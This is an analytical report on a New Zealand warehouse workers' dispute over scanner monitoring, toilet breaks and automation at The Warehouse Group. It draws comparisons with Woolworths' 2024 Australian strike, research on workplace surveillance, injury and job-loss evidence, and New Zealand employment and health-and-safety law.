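Scanning devices can be decades old as a technology, but their age is also a poor guide to whether AI is involved, because that depends mostly on the software that analyses their records. A supplier can replace that software while a company keeps the same scanners for years, and workers would see no difference in the devices they hold. Nothing public suggests that this has happened at The Warehouse Group.

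Specialists have not settled where inference begins. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) found no earlier work that analysed the AI Act's concept of inference in greater technical detail. A union organiser who calls the whole arrangement "AI" is using the term loosely, but experts have not set a precise boundary for it.

In the European Union, the AI Act, including its bans on certain practices, applies to a system only if it meets the Act's definition of AI. The Act imposes extra duties for some AI systems that monitor or evaluate workers. An employer there could avoid those duties by using a simple threshold instead of a learned model, but data protection law would still apply. CNIL fined Amazon over stored scan times and fixed limits, and the case did not depend on whether Amazon was using AI.

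The word "AI" also helped the story get coverage abroad, where a supervisor asking about a gap in a scan log would hardly have made news. But the broader term "algorithmic management" fits the union's complaint better. It covers software that assigns, times or rates work, or disciplines workers, whether or not the software is AI. A worker questioned by a supervisor feels the same embarrassment whether the alert came from a learned model or a fixed limit.

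### Records that would settle the question

The name and version of The Warehouse Group's software, and a list of the optional parts the company uses, would help establish what supervisors can see. Suppliers often sell labour management software, which compares workers with time standards, separately from stock-tracking software. Manhattan Associates offers both, and an undated trade profile reported that the company was introducing its warehouse system. If the company has only the stock software, supervisors may have little more than scan times and simple counts. If it also has the labour software, they probably have scores and lists of gaps between scans.

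The software's settings would be more informative than its name. The software would almost certainly flag ordinary toilet visits if its alert limit were five minutes, but probably not if the limit were 30 minutes. It would also help to know whether the target includes personal time, over what period the company averages scores, and whether workers must enter a reason for being away. The company would need to give the settings from early 2026 as well as the current ones, because Courtney began pursuing the complaint around March and said matters later improved.

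Supervisors may ignore a report that the software produces, or build their own from exported scan times. The reports they open are therefore better evidence of how they use the data than a supplier's brochure is. Many systems log who has viewed what, which could show whether anybody regularly looked at individual gaps between scans.

The most direct evidence would be notes, messages and warning letters from conversations about gaps in scanning. If supervisors often asked about absences of five to fifteen minutes, and workers often answered that they had been to the toilet, the union would be largely right about what happened, even if it was wrong about AI. Its claim would look much weaker if the records showed only questions about broken scanners and hour-long absences, although supervisors may not write down a reprimand they give in an aisle. The company could release a summary without naming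 anyone. Workers could also request their own scan records under New Zealand privacy law and compare the gaps with the times a supervisor spoke to them.

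## What close monitoring does to warehouse workers

Monitoring tends to raise workers' stress, and it does little to improve their performance unless it has a clear purpose. Warehouse workers describe skipping breaks and hurrying to the toilet, mostly in places where anyone who falls behind a target risks discipline. These accounts come largely from interviews and unions, so they are better evidence that this happens than of how common it is. The closest parallel to the New Zealand dispute is a 2024 strike at Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain.

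### What employers and critics expect

An employer that knows how long each task takes can work out how many people it needs on a busy night. In RNZ's *Can workers say no to controversial headsets?* (2024), Woolworths' New Zealand business gave this as a reason for timing work and said the times also help it see who needs training. Scan records can show who put the wrong item in a bin. Employers can also argue that a measured standard is fairer than a supervisor's impression, because a worker who always gets the heavy pallets can point to the figures. A standard that allows enough time for a careful lift might also make the work safer.

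Critics worry that workers who fall behind, for example by losing four minutes to a blocked aisle, may make up the time by lifting carelessly or by not stopping for water or the toilet. Being measured may also be stressful, even for workers who meet the target. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021), a review of the research, lists higher productivity, better planning and more safety as possible benefits, and more stress and less job satisfaction as possible harms.

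### What psychologists have measured

Ravid, White and colleagues combined earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* and compared different kinds of monitoring. They found no improvement in performance where monitoring had no explicit purpose. Workers had more positive attitudes where the employer monitored them openly and less invasively, but monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took.

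*The Invisible Eye?* reports a more encouraging result for employers. In the first of the two call centres in its second field study, employees who were assessed more often had higher-quality calls. But a supervisor who has listened to a call can tell the employee what to do differently, whereas a warehouse worker can learn from a pick rate only to go faster. Supervisors who assess people often may also be better supervisors in other ways.

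Much of this research comes from laboratory tasks and offices, where people have a toilet nearby and seldom lift anything heavy. Averages across many workplaces are also a poor guide to any one of them, because managers use monitoring results so differently.

In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg distinguish monitoring meant to develop workers from monitoring meant to control them. The name of Woolworths' programme has elements of both.

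### How Woolworths enforced a 100 percent target

Woolworths introduced its Coaching and Productivity Framework ("the Framework") in early 2024 in warehouses run by its distribution arm, Primary Connect. The most detailed public description of it is The New Daily's *Why Woolworths workers can't sleep at night* (2024). Its writer, Lauren Kate Kelly, was a doctoral researcher who also worked with the United Workers Union, which represented the workers. This gave her good access to them, but she was not a neutral observer.

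Woolworths workers wore headsets that gave them their tasks, and the company set an expected time for each task using engineered standards, the stopwatch method described earlier. Dario Mujkic, the United Workers Union's logistics director, said in The New Daily's *Woolworths workers strike over wages and ‘stopwatch’ system* that the system "tells you if you've taken too long".

Woolworths already had pick rates, but managers did not enforce the goal of 100 percent until the Framework made it a requirement. A worker who fell short might get a "tap on the shoulder", followed by notice of a 12-week coaching programme. During coaching, a manager watched the worker's movements and checked their speed against a list. One worker told Kelly that managers followed people around with a clipboard, and that it felt degrading. Mujkic said that a worker would receive two warnings and then lose their job,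 and that this could take as little as 12 weeks.

Even workers who are faster than the standard on average will sometimes miss a strict daily minimum, because nobody works at exactly the same pace every day. Suppose a worker averages 104 percent of the standard, and daily scores typically vary by about 6 points either way (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6). That worker will miss the standard on about one day in four, and would have to average about 110 percent to miss it on only one day in 20. If the employer looked at the average of a five-day week instead, the worker on 104 percent would fall short in only about one week in 15.

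It isn't clear which of these Woolworths did. OHS Reps' *WORKERS ON STRIKE OVER SAFETY CONCERNS*, published on a union movement website for safety representatives, claims that workers had to score 100 percent on every task, every day. But a worker who spoke to Kelly worried about an average. Kelly also reports that workers did not know what 100 percent meant in practice, and that rates seemed to change and differ between departments.

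Woolworths said it had designed the Framework with safety in mind, and that the standard was a pace a person of reasonable skill and effort could safely keep up for a whole shift. It said the Framework allowed for "gap times", including rest breaks, fatigue and unavoidable delays, and exempted workers who could not meet the standard because of pregnancy, disability or injury.

Workers told Kelly that they skipped breaks and ignored safety measures to keep up, and some said they lay awake worrying about their pick rate. These accounts do not necessarily contradict Woolworths' description, because an allowance helps only if workers know about it and trust it. Workers who could not say how Woolworths calculated their score had little reason to assume that it allowed for toilet visits.

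### The 2024 strike

The workers' side filed a dispute with the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, in April 2024, well before the strike. OHS Reps counts more than 2,200 individual disputes in all. Woolworths then paused the Framework. If the Framework had resumed, it would have covered about 8,000 permanent workers at 15 distribution centres and affected several thousand casual workers from labour-hire agencies.

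*Woolworths' dilemma* (2025), a teaching case for business students, places the pause in the run-up to Christmas, but Kelly had already reported it in October, so the Framework had operated for only a few months before it was paused. The strikers were trying to stop the Framework from coming back, and their accounts of stress describe both what they had experienced and what they feared.

The strike began on 21 November 2024, when more than 1,500 workers walked out at three distribution centres in Victoria and one in New South Wales. They wanted Woolworths to abolish the Framework and pay every worker at least A$38 an hour. Woolworths Group said in an update on 3 December 2024 that it had been negotiating in good faith for over four months. According to HR Leader's *‘We’re humans, not robots’*, Woolworths presented the strike as mainly about wages, but the Framework was a huge issue for the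 workers.

On 6 December the tribunal barred the United Workers Union from blocking access to one of the four sites. The next day, after 17 days on strike, the workers voted to accept a revised offer. On 9 December 2024, Woolworths Group estimated that the dispute had so far cost its Australian food business A$140 million in sales and A$50–60 million in operating profit, and it expected further losses while it restocked its shops.

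### What the settlement changed

Woolworths Group gave the total pay rise as about 11 percent over three years. *Does the Responsible AI Guidance Adequately Protect Māori in Predictive Workplace Safety* (Knobel, 2026), an article in a New Zealand health and safety journal, gives 12.84 percent. Woolworths said the rises varied by site and year, and the variation between sites may explain part of the difference.

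Woolworths and the United Workers Union disagree more about the Framework. Woolworths said only that it had "addressed" workers' concerns about performance metrics, while the union claimed to have broken the link between measuring speed and "automatic punishment" (The New Daily, 2024). OHS Reps' *WOOLWORTHS & LINEAGE WAREHOUSE WORKERS SAVE CHRISTMAS* also reports that Woolworths agreed not to discipline people for failing to work at 100 percent at all times.

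Scott (2024), in *Australia*, a World Socialist Web Site article, called the same deal a sellout, arguing that the Framework would stay, with a manager instead of an algorithm deciding whom to punish. The site is hostile to union leaders, and Scott was writing two days after the vote, when few details were public. But the article quotes the United Workers Union's own description of the new clause, the most informative evidence available. According to the union, the clause said that Woolworths would not discipline workers "for the speed that they can work at" and acknowledged that not everyone can pick at 100 percent.

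The word "can" is open to interpretation. The clause seems to protect a worker of 60 who picks at 88 percent and could go no faster without getting hurt, but it may not protect a worker of 25 who picks at the same rate if a manager believes they are holding back. So the settlement probably gave slower workers real protection, as the United Workers Union said, while letting Woolworths continue to measure everyone, as Scott said.

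Later evidence fits this reading. Knobel wrote in July 2026 that Woolworths was still using a softened form of the system and had promised to consult workers about future technology. Knobel does not explain how the softened version works or say whether Woolworths has disciplined anyone under it.

### Whether the Framework was AI

Courtney's complaint about "AI" at The Warehouse has a close precedent in how people described the Framework. HR Leader and Tim Kennedy, the United Workers Union's national secretary, both called it AI. Knobel describes an AI model that could not distinguish inefficiency from safe working. The New Daily more cautiously used the word "algorithmic".

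These accounts describe a set of standard times and a score. None describes software that learned from data, so the Framework was probably not AI in any strict sense, unless Woolworths used a learned model that it has not made public. Standard times and scores are both old. *When algorithmic management was new*, by O'Neill, Kelly and colleagues, traces engineered standards in Australia's grocery industry to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

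New South Wales has since passed a safety law that makes the distinction less important. The law covers any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, so it could cover a simple time limit. Employers will have to ensure these systems do not lead to unsafe workloads, unreasonable performance tracking or excessive surveillance, according to the NSW Government. The law received assent in February 2026, but its main duties had not taken effect by April.

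### The same headsets in New Zealand

New Zealand's main supermarket groups use similar equipment. Foodstuffs told RNZ that its distribution centres had used voice-directed headsets for 20 years. At the start of a task, the headset gives a recommended time based on what a trained person could safely do, and at the end it reports how long the worker took. Foodstuffs' statement did not cover what happens to people who regularly take longer.

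Woolworths New Zealand at first told the NZ Herald that its headsets gave workers tasks but no time limits. The headsets did give a time for each task, and Woolworths later said its first statement was inaccurate "due to a misunderstanding". It still maintained that it did not share or compare workers' performance, and said that it set the standards with local unions.

The correction is relevant to The Warehouse because it shows how a large employer can wrongly deny what its own system does without necessarily lying, because its press office may not know what a worker hears on a headset. The same could apply to Richard Parker's more emphatic denial that the company tracks bathroom use.

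Workers at Woolworths' New Zealand sites disagreed about the headsets. One told the NZ Herald that the targets were stressful and often unattainable, and that "every move is analysed". Another said trying to beat a personal best was a bit of fun, but acknowledged that others struggled. A third said that teams were already short-staffed and that rushing to pack pallets was dangerous. All three spoke anonymously. Woolworths had asked their union, then called First Union, to stop its members from talking to the media, which may have kept both critics and supporters quiet.

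The worker who enjoyed the headset presumably had little trouble keeping up. People who are slower because of age, injury or illness experience the same target very differently, and an average across the whole workforce can hide that difference.

### Injuries and skipped toilet breaks

Much of the evidence that fast targets cause injuries is testimony. The Woolworths workers who described cutting corners had no obvious reason to make this up, since ignoring safety rules could get them disciplined. But the public accounts of the dispute do not compare injury rates before and after the Framework began, and a few months would have been too short for a reliable comparison.

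Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 Amazon workers in Britain, visited two sites in Manchester and spoke to managers for the *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*. Workers described a constant push to meet targets. One, whom the researchers call Aleah, did not really know how Amazon calculated her target, only that missing it could lead to coaching and perhaps discipline. Workers at Woolworths had said much the same, which suggests that Amazon is not the only employer with opaque targets.

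The researchers also gathered material on picket lines and received background information from union organisers, so they may have heard more from unhappy workers than from contented ones. Amazon replied that it had 50 percent fewer injuries than other retail and logistics businesses in the UK. That figure does not isolate the effect of a target, because it compares whole companies that differ in machinery, goods and perhaps the way they report injuries.

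The evidence about toilet breaks is thinner. *Surveillance in Australian Workplaces* (Kelly, 2024), a United Workers Union submission to a parliamentary inquiry in Victoria, mentions workers "racing to the bathroom" to stay within their permitted time off task. It draws on interviews with members, delegates and organisers in several industries but leaves out employers' names to protect the workers, so it doesn't show which workplaces had such a limit or whether any was a warehouse. RNZ also relayed reports from Australia that workers using the headsets complained of too little flexibility for bathroom breaks. One woman's headset allowed 14 minutes to pick 96 items from several locations, or just under nine seconds an item.

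Kelly wrote both the submission and the newspaper article that describes the Framework, and co-wrote the history of engineered standards, so these documents should not count as independent confirmation of each other. That does not make the workers' accounts false, but they reached the public through one researcher with close ties to their union.

Unions sometimes survey their members to estimate what percentage of workers put off going to the toilet. Angry workers are more likely to respond than contented ones, so the result may be too high. Employers' surveys can produce a figure that is too low if staff doubt that their answers are anonymous. Even an accurate figure would need to be compared with figures for other jobs, because nurses, teachers and drivers also put off going to the toilet when nobody is timing them.

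### What holding on does to the body

Most adults urinate every three or four hours during the day, or two or three times in an eight-hour shift. Putting off one toilet visit is uncomfortable but rarely harms a healthy person. Urinating helps flush bacteria out of the bladder, though, so regularly putting it off may make infections more likely. Doctors are less sure of this than of the harm from drinking too little. Workers who stop drinking fluids to avoid needing the toilet risk dehydration and, over time, kidney stones. Walking and lifting for a whole shift makes dehydration more likely.

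The longer stool stays in the body, the more water the bowel absorbs from it, so the stool hardens and is more difficult to pass. People who often ignore the urge to defecate can become constipated, and straining can then cause haemorrhoids or small tears.

Some workers cannot put off going to the toilet. Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, which inflame the bowel, can leave a person only minutes to reach one, as can irritable bowel syndrome or an ordinary stomach infection. Pregnant women need to urinate more often, and a bladder infection is more dangerous for them because it can spread to the kidneys. An overactive bladder and, in men, an enlarged prostate become more common with age. Some blood pressure tablets make the body produce more urine. After childbirth, some women leak urine when they lift something heavy, which warehouse workers do often.

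Age may matter at The Warehouse, because some of the workers have been there a long time. A healthy adult can usually put off a bowel movement for some time, so any accidents of the kind Courtney described more likely involved somebody who was ill. That would make the allegation less strange than it first sounds, but it would also weaken the link to monitoring. A person with sudden diarrhoea at the far end of a very large building might have an accident even if no one was timing them.

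An exemption like the one at Woolworths can help people with a long-term condition only if they tell their employer about it. Knobel (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk and Neuroinclusion*, raises this problem for workers with autism or ADHD, who may keep quiet for fear of stigma while the software marks them as underperforming. The article presents no measurements, but its argument applies at least as well to bowel disease, which many people would find harder to mention to a supervisor. A general allowance for toilet visits does not require workers to disclose a condition.

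### What this means for The Warehouse

This evidence makes Courtney's explanation plausible. How many workers would put off going to the toilet probably depends on what happens to those who fall behind, and the Woolworths case may be a poor guide to that. Woolworths enforced a 100 percent target with warnings and dismissal. Parker has said only that The Warehouse Group monitors efficiency, and neither he nor Courtney has publicly described a minimum pick rate or a penalty for missing one.

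An anonymous survey of everyone at the two distribution centres, run by someone neither side employs, would be more useful than further comparisons with Australia. It could record how often people put off going to the toilet, and whether the reason was the scanner, a supervisor or the distance. If staff who work in the same buildings without a scanner put off going just as often, the scanner would be an unlikely cause.

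## Drones, the picking robot and jobs

The drones and the picking robot will probably reduce the amount of work in the company's distribution centres, even if the company makes nobody redundant. An employer can shrink a team by leaving vacancies unfilled, moving people to other jobs and hiring fewer temporary workers. The company's sales are barely growing and it has promised investors lower costs, so new work is unlikely to fill all the hours the machines save.

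### How a stocktaking drone works

A distribution centre's stock record lists which pallet should be at each location in the racks. Errors build up when people put a pallet in the wrong place, miss a scan or tear a label. Without drones, stock counters find these errors by going along the racks and reading the labels. They ride a lift truck to reach the upper levels.

Satellite navigation is unreliable indoors, so a stocktaking drone finds its position by comparing what its cameras and other sensors detect with a map of the aisles. It stops at a location and photographs the label, and software reads the barcode and checks it against the stock record. A mismatch may be the wrong pallet, an empty space, a pallet missing from the record or an unreadable label. A worker goes to each mismatch and either moves the pallet or corrects the record.

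Drones at Southern Glazer's Wine & Spirits, an American drinks distributor, check reserve storage, where pallets are kept until pickers need them, while people pick nearby, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Southern Glazer’s Wine & Spirits deploys Corvus Robotics drone inventory system*. At an Air New Zealand warehouse in Auckland, the drone is attached to a robot, according to Newstalk ZB's *Air NZ receives robot-tethered drone in Spark private 5G warehouse project* (2025).

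People still have to count the shelves from which pickers take single items, because a drone's camera outside a pallet cannot show how many kettles remain in an open carton. But manual counting takes time at every location, whereas after a drone flight a worker visits only the locations with a problem.

Drones can also add to the monitoring of workers. Robotics 24/7's *Corvus Robotics expands drone inventory system deployment at Southern Glazer's* reports the maker's claim that its time-stamped footage helps managers trace the cause of an error and coach staff. A manager could combine such footage with scan records to identify who misplaced a pallet. Courtney's published complaints do not include this use of drones.

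### How goods-to-person automation works

Goods-to-person automation brings goods to the picker, who would walk to them in a conventional distribution centre. Workers unpack cartons into bins, which machinery stores in a dense block of racks. When an order arrives, a shuttle or robot brings the right bin to a fixed station, where a screen or light shows the worker how many items to take. The worker puts them in the customer's order, and the machinery returns the bin and brings the next one.

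A goods-to-person system removes the walking and searching, but a person still picks up the goods. A robot arm that grasps items would replace that person as well. Courtney's "large robot" could be either, but Parker's term, "goods-to-person automation", suggests machinery that still needs people at the stations. Neither Courtney nor Parker has said how many people it needs.

Walking and driving often take up about half of a picker's time, so reducing that travel can save many hours of work. Suppose a centre picks 10,000 order lines a day. If workers on foot each pick 100 lines an hour, the job takes 100 hours. If workers at stations each pick 250 an hour, it takes 40 hours, plus perhaps another 15 to fill the bins and clear jams. That saves 45 hours of work a day, or six shifts of seven and a half hours.

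Work at the station is also more repetitive and more visible. An eight-minute absence leaves a gap in the log in either job, but at a station it also leaves a queue of bins. A company could have someone cover the station during toilet breaks, but it would have to include that person in its staffing.

### What the company has told investors

The products the company uses and the date the drones arrived are not public. The Warehouse Group's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes other changes to its supply chain, including RELEX, software that uses AI to forecast demand and set order quantities. The report's passage on distribution centres does not mention drones or a picking robot.

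The clearest advance notice of automation came well before the strike, on 2 October 2025, when The Warehouse Group (2025) told investors that future spending would go partly to "implement new automation in our distribution centre to improve our efficiencies". The company has two centres but mentioned only one, probably Auckland, where it was installing the robot 13 months later. It is unclear whether the company had also told its workers by October 2025.

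The robot may be a fairly modest investment. Capital spending was NZ$21.1 million in the financial year that ended on 2 August 2026, mainly on stores, according to the company's results release, which Sharechat republished as *WHS*. If stores took more than half, less than about NZ$10.5 million was left for everything else, including the distribution centres. The robot could still cost more than that if the company leases it or pays for most of it after August.

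### Why the company wants lower costs

The company's operating profit fell from NZ$28.9 million in the 2024 financial year to NZ$1.3 million in 2025, on sales of NZ$3.1 billion. After interest, tax and other items, it lost NZ$2.8 million in 2025 and paid no dividend.

In the 2026 results, operating profit rose to NZ$22.6 million. The company cut its "cost of doing business", which includes wages, rent and other running costs, by NZ$29.8 million to 31.8 percent of sales. To reach its target of below 31 percent at the current level of sales, it would have to cut about another NZ$24 million a year.

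Ten days before the strike, the company set a much higher goal of NZ$100 million in operating profit within three to five years, according to Sharechat's *WHS* of 2 November 2026, a copy of another release to the stock exchange. The plan includes a "lower-cost integrated supply chain", though it does not depend on any single measure. The company did not say in the release how much of the saving should come from labour. Still, distribution workers had good reason to think the company would look for savings in their buildings.

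Its competitors are automating too. Briscoe Group, which owns Briscoes Homeware and Rebel Sport, has built a 25,000-square-metre distribution centre at Drury in South Auckland to replace an 8,000-square-metre one. Supply Chain Channel reports that Briscoe invested at least NZ$100 million and that the centre uses automated shuttles and goods-to-person stations from the Austrian company KNAPP. Ragtrader's *Rebel Sport NZ rejigs store fulfilment model* reports that it was due to open in stages through 2026. Briscoe wants to keep less stock in shops and replenish them more often from Drury, which gives it a further reason to automate.

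Kmart, the Australian discount chain, competes more directly with The Warehouse. In 2023 it opened a 40,000-square-metre distribution centre in Hamilton and put self-navigating stock-checking robots in all its New Zealand stores, according to Scoop's *Kmart Harnesses Growth In New Zealand With A Brand-new Distribution Centre*. *Kmart Group holds profit growth despite impacts* (Christopher Kelly, 2026) reports that the group, which includes Target, earned A$1.1 billion before tax on sales of A$11.75 billion. The group attributed part of its earnings growth to productivity, helped by digitising its stores, sourcing and supply chain. Robots would not give The Warehouse some of Kmart's advantages, such as a far larger Australian business, but Kmart's margins mean it can afford to cut prices.

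### The job cuts workers remember

Workers who had spent 15 years in the distribution centres by 2026 were there during the 2020 restructuring, which cut about 1,000 jobs elsewhere in the business, many of them in shops.

In February 2026, nine months before the strike, The Warehouse Group (2026) confirmed a second round of job cuts. It would cut about 270 head office roles as it moved parts of its technology, accounting, payroll and call centre work to Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian outsourcing company. The Warehouse Group expected labour savings of about NZ$70 million over five years and listed access to Tata's technology, "including AI", among the benefits of the deal.

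The first round of redundancies was part of a general reorganisation during the pandemic, and the second mainly moved office work to a contractor, so neither shows that a machine replaced a distribution worker. But they do show that the company will make large numbers of people redundant when it considers its costs too high, so Parker's assurance about the machines answers only part of the workers' fear. The company could later reorganise a distribution centre for several reasons, and the workers who lost their jobs might never know how much the robot had contributed.

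### How a team can shrink without redundancies

In an invented example, twelve permanent workers count stock. The company introduces drones, moves five of the counters to vacant picking jobs and takes on three temporary workers to check the mismatches.

| | Before the drones | After the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent workers counting stock | 12 | 7 |
| Temporary workers counting stock | 0 | 3 |
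| Former counters now picking | 0 | 5 |
| Permanent workers made redundant | 0 | 0 |

Courtney's statement about a smaller team and Parker's statements about redundancies and extra temporary roles would all be true here.

The table leaves out the people the company would otherwise have hired. Without the drones, it would have kept twelve counters and recruited five new pickers, employing 17 people instead of 15, three of whom are temporary. The drones therefore mean two fewer jobs overall and five fewer permanent ones, even though every original worker still has a job. The people who miss out probably don't know it, and the union does not represent them because they never worked there.

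Attrition, meaning people retiring or resigning, can achieve the same thing across a whole site. Suppose a distribution centre has 300 permanent workers, 12 percent leave each year and the company replaces half of those who leave. After three years it has about 249 workers. If only 5 percent leave each year, as might happen where many people stay for decades, it still has about 278. A company with such a stable workforce would have to wait longer for savings or make people redundant.

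The Warehouse Group has some financial reason to cut jobs by leaving vacancies open, which avoids redundancy payments. The February restructure was expected to cost about NZ$6 million in redundancy payments and related costs, or roughly NZ$22,000 for each of the 270 roles. Leaving vacancies open can still make the remaining jobs harder if the work does not fall as fast as the headcount.

Cuts to temporary work can be even harder to see. If a site uses 40 agency workers for the Christmas peak one year and 25 the next, it has cut 15 seasonal jobs without ending a permanent position. It could also keep all 40 and give them shorter shifts. Both changes would appear in a record of all hours worked, including agency hours, but not in a count of redundancies.

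### What happened to jobs elsewhere

Companies that use drones have published much more about stock errors than about jobs. ChannelLife's *Southern Glazer's expands inventory drones to nine sites* (2026) reports that more than 40 drones made about 5,000 flights at nine American distribution centres over 18 months and found more than 35,000 confirmed errors. These are promotional figures from the drone maker and its customer, and they do not include the number of stock counters before and after the drones arrived.

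These figures allow a rough estimate of the follow-up work. If each error took a worker ten minutes to resolve, all 35,000 would have taken about 5,800 hours. Spread over nine sites and 18 months, that is around 430 hours per site per year, or about a quarter of one full-time job. False alarms would add to this, and so would a steadier flight schedule, since the company introduced the drones gradually. Even several times as much follow-up would need only one or two people per site.

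Ikea has used drones in shops and distribution centres. In a statement titled *One hundred drones now used across IKEA retail for stock inventory*, Ingka Group, the main operator of Ikea stores, says that 100 drones count stock outside working hours and are good for staff wellbeing. Rogerson (2024), in *Ikea installs AI-powered drones in warehouses*, reports that a newer model, trialled for a year in Belgium, can fly around the clock alongside people. Rogerson expects the drones to free up employees who would otherwise count stock. Neither source covers whether those employees moved to other work or eventually left without being replaced.

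In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents in which the company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives hoped robots would let Amazon sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce, which would otherwise have to grow by more than 600,000 people. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

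Amazon's plan depended on growth. A company that doubles its sales can automate heavily and still keep all its staff, but one that automates while sales are flat has to cut hours. The Warehouse Group is much closer to the second case. Its comparable sales rose only 0.4 percent in the 2026 financial year, and it hopes to add four or five shops a year to its network of about 216.

Sales in dollars understate the work in a distribution centre, though, because people there handle items. The number of items sold rose 4.6 percent in the 2025 financial year, while the average price fell. Roughly two points of that rise came from an extra trading week, so underlying volume grew by perhaps 2.5 to 3 percent. If a centre handled 3 percent more goods and automation raised its output per hour by 10 percent, it would still need about 6 percent fewer hours of labour.

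Studies of individual firms often find that those that adopt robots later employ more people. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) estimates that adopting robots raised Spanish manufacturers' output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and their employment by about 10 percent. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) also found that French manufacturers that adopted robots grew, but that their competitors shrank. Across an industry, a 20-percentage-point increase in robot adoption was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment.

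The French result shows that judging automation only by the firms that adopt it can be misleading, because some of their new jobs come at their rivals' expense. Both studies cover factories, many of which can export more when their costs fall, whereas a New Zealand retailer has to win customers mostly from other retailers in the same small market. The Warehouse Group might add jobs if automation helped it take sales from Kmart and Briscoe, but both rivals are automating too.

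### Whether the machines make the work safer

Parker is partly right that drones keep people from working at height. Falls from height are rare but can kill or disable, and a drone that checks the upper racks removes most of the routine trips up. Workers still have to go up to fix errors, so the benefit depends on how many errors the drones find and whether the company starts counting stock more often.

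The argument does not apply to the picking robot. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, compares injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses in the United States. Severe injuries were about 40 percent less common at the robotic sites, but non-severe ones were about 77 percent more common. A likely explanation is that robots remove some of the more dangerous tasks and leave people with faster, more repetitive ones.

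Those two percentages can mean more injuries overall. A site with 40 severe and 60 minor injuries a year would go to 24 severe and about 106 minor, raising the total from 100 to about 130. Many people would accept that change if the severe injuries included broken backs and the minor ones were mostly sore wrists, but repeated strain can also cause lasting disability. Amazon's targets may also have contributed to the injuries, in which case a retailer that set a slower pace at its stations could get more of the benefit with less of the harm.

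The company's published injury rate is too broad to test Parker's claim. It rose from 23.0 recordable injuries per million hours worked in the 2024 financial year to 30.2 in 2025, which is about six a year for every 100 full-time workers. The rate covers the whole group, including its shops, and does not separate injuries by severity. Separate rates for severe and minor injuries at each distribution centre would show whether the drones and the robot were affecting injuries.

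### Losing a job after 15 to 30 years

Courtney was right about unemployment. In a trading update on 13 November, the day after the strike, the company's chief executive, Mark Stirton, also said it was at its highest rate in 11 years, to explain why families were spending cautiously (Sharechat, *WHS provides FY27 first quarter trading update*). The weak economy makes the company want to save money, but it also makes it harder for anyone the company lets go to find work.

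Long-serving workers who are laid off tend to lose more in earnings than the average unemployed person. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied workers in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s who had been with their employer for at least six years and lost their jobs when it cut back. Several years later, their earnings were still about 25 percent below the expected level. Many had worked in heavy industry in a declining region, so the figure may be too high for Auckland or Christchurch.

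The reasons for such losses also apply to warehouses. Someone who has spent 20 years in one distribution centre knows its layout, products and people, but a new employer will pay little for that knowledge. The worker may not have applied for a job since the 1990s or 2000s, and may be competing with people half their age for physically demanding work. Other warehouses may have fewer vacancies if they are also automating.

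Redeployment within the company avoids most of this if the person can do the new job. A stock counter in their late fifties who moves to picking might have to walk and lift far more, with a scanner recording their pace. If they can't keep up and resign a year later, the company would record a successful redeployment followed by an ordinary resignation.

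## What New Zealand law already requires

In the statement Tilo quotes, Richard Parker promised that The Warehouse Group would consult its staff and try to retrain and redeploy them "in line with our obligations". As the law stood in November 2026, those obligations concerned the process for making decisions about jobs more than the outcome. The company had to share information with staff and listen to them before ending anyone's job, but it could replace people with machines, and it owed redundancy pay only if the employment agreement provided for it. It also had to give workers access to toilets, although no statute expressly gave them a right to use them outside scheduled breaks.

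### Toilet visits outside scheduled breaks

The *Employment Relations Act 2000* (New Zealand Legislation, 2000) is the country's main law on employment and unions. As amended to June 2026, it entitles a worker on an eight-hour shift to two paid ten-minute rest breaks and a 30-minute meal break. If the worker and the employer do not agree on times, the meal break falls in the middle of the shift and the rest breaks halfway through each half, so far as is practicable. With breaks at those times, the longest stretch without one is a little under two hours.

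Most healthy people can manage that, but a ten-minute break is short in a very large building. If the nearest toilet is three minutes away, walking there and back takes six minutes. *Rest and breaks*, the government guidance from Employment New Zealand, describes breaks as a chance to rest, refresh and "take care of personal matters", but the break rules in the Act do not mention toilets. The Act requires extra breaks for breastfeeding, where reasonable and practicable, but has no equivalent for people who need the toilet between breaks.

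Health and safety law fills much of this gap. The *Health and Safety at Work (General Risk and Workplace Management) Regulations 2016* require a business, so far as is reasonably practicable, to provide enough adequate toilets and keep them clean, safe and accessible. The business must consider the size of the workplace and the make-up of the workforce, so an older workforce in a huge building may need more toilets, or closer ones. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to NZ$50,000.

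WorkSafe's *General risk and workplace management*, guidance from the health and safety regulator, adds that a business's main duty of care includes "ensuring access to those facilities". WorkSafe's guidance for road crews says that workers should be able to reach toilets "freely and reasonably", that employers should not expect them to spend their breaks travelling there, and that there should be enough people on site for someone to leave their post. Its forestry guidance also uses the phrase "freely and reasonably". Neither document was written for warehouses, but the same regulations apply, and toilet access is surely easier to provide in a building in Auckland than on a remote hillside.

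Sprintlaw, a law firm, similarly advises employers to treat it as a compliance problem if workers regularly cannot get to a toilet when they reasonably need to. An employer that allowed toilet visits only during scheduled breaks would therefore probably be breaking the law.

The law is less clear when an employer lets workers use the toilet but reprimands them for taking too long. Some will avoid going if they expect a reprimand, so a court might well decide that they don't have reasonable access. No New Zealand court appears to have ruled on the point, so the company could argue that asking about an absence is ordinary supervision.

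Penalties under the main statute, the *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015*, can be much larger than those in the regulations. The Act sets a maximum fine of NZ$500,000 for a company that fails in a health and safety duty, and NZ$1.5 million if the failure exposes someone to a risk of death, serious injury or serious illness. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the company intended the failure. Still, a prosecution over toilet access in an ordinary warehouse would be unusual, and an inspector would be more likely to order the employer to fix the problem.

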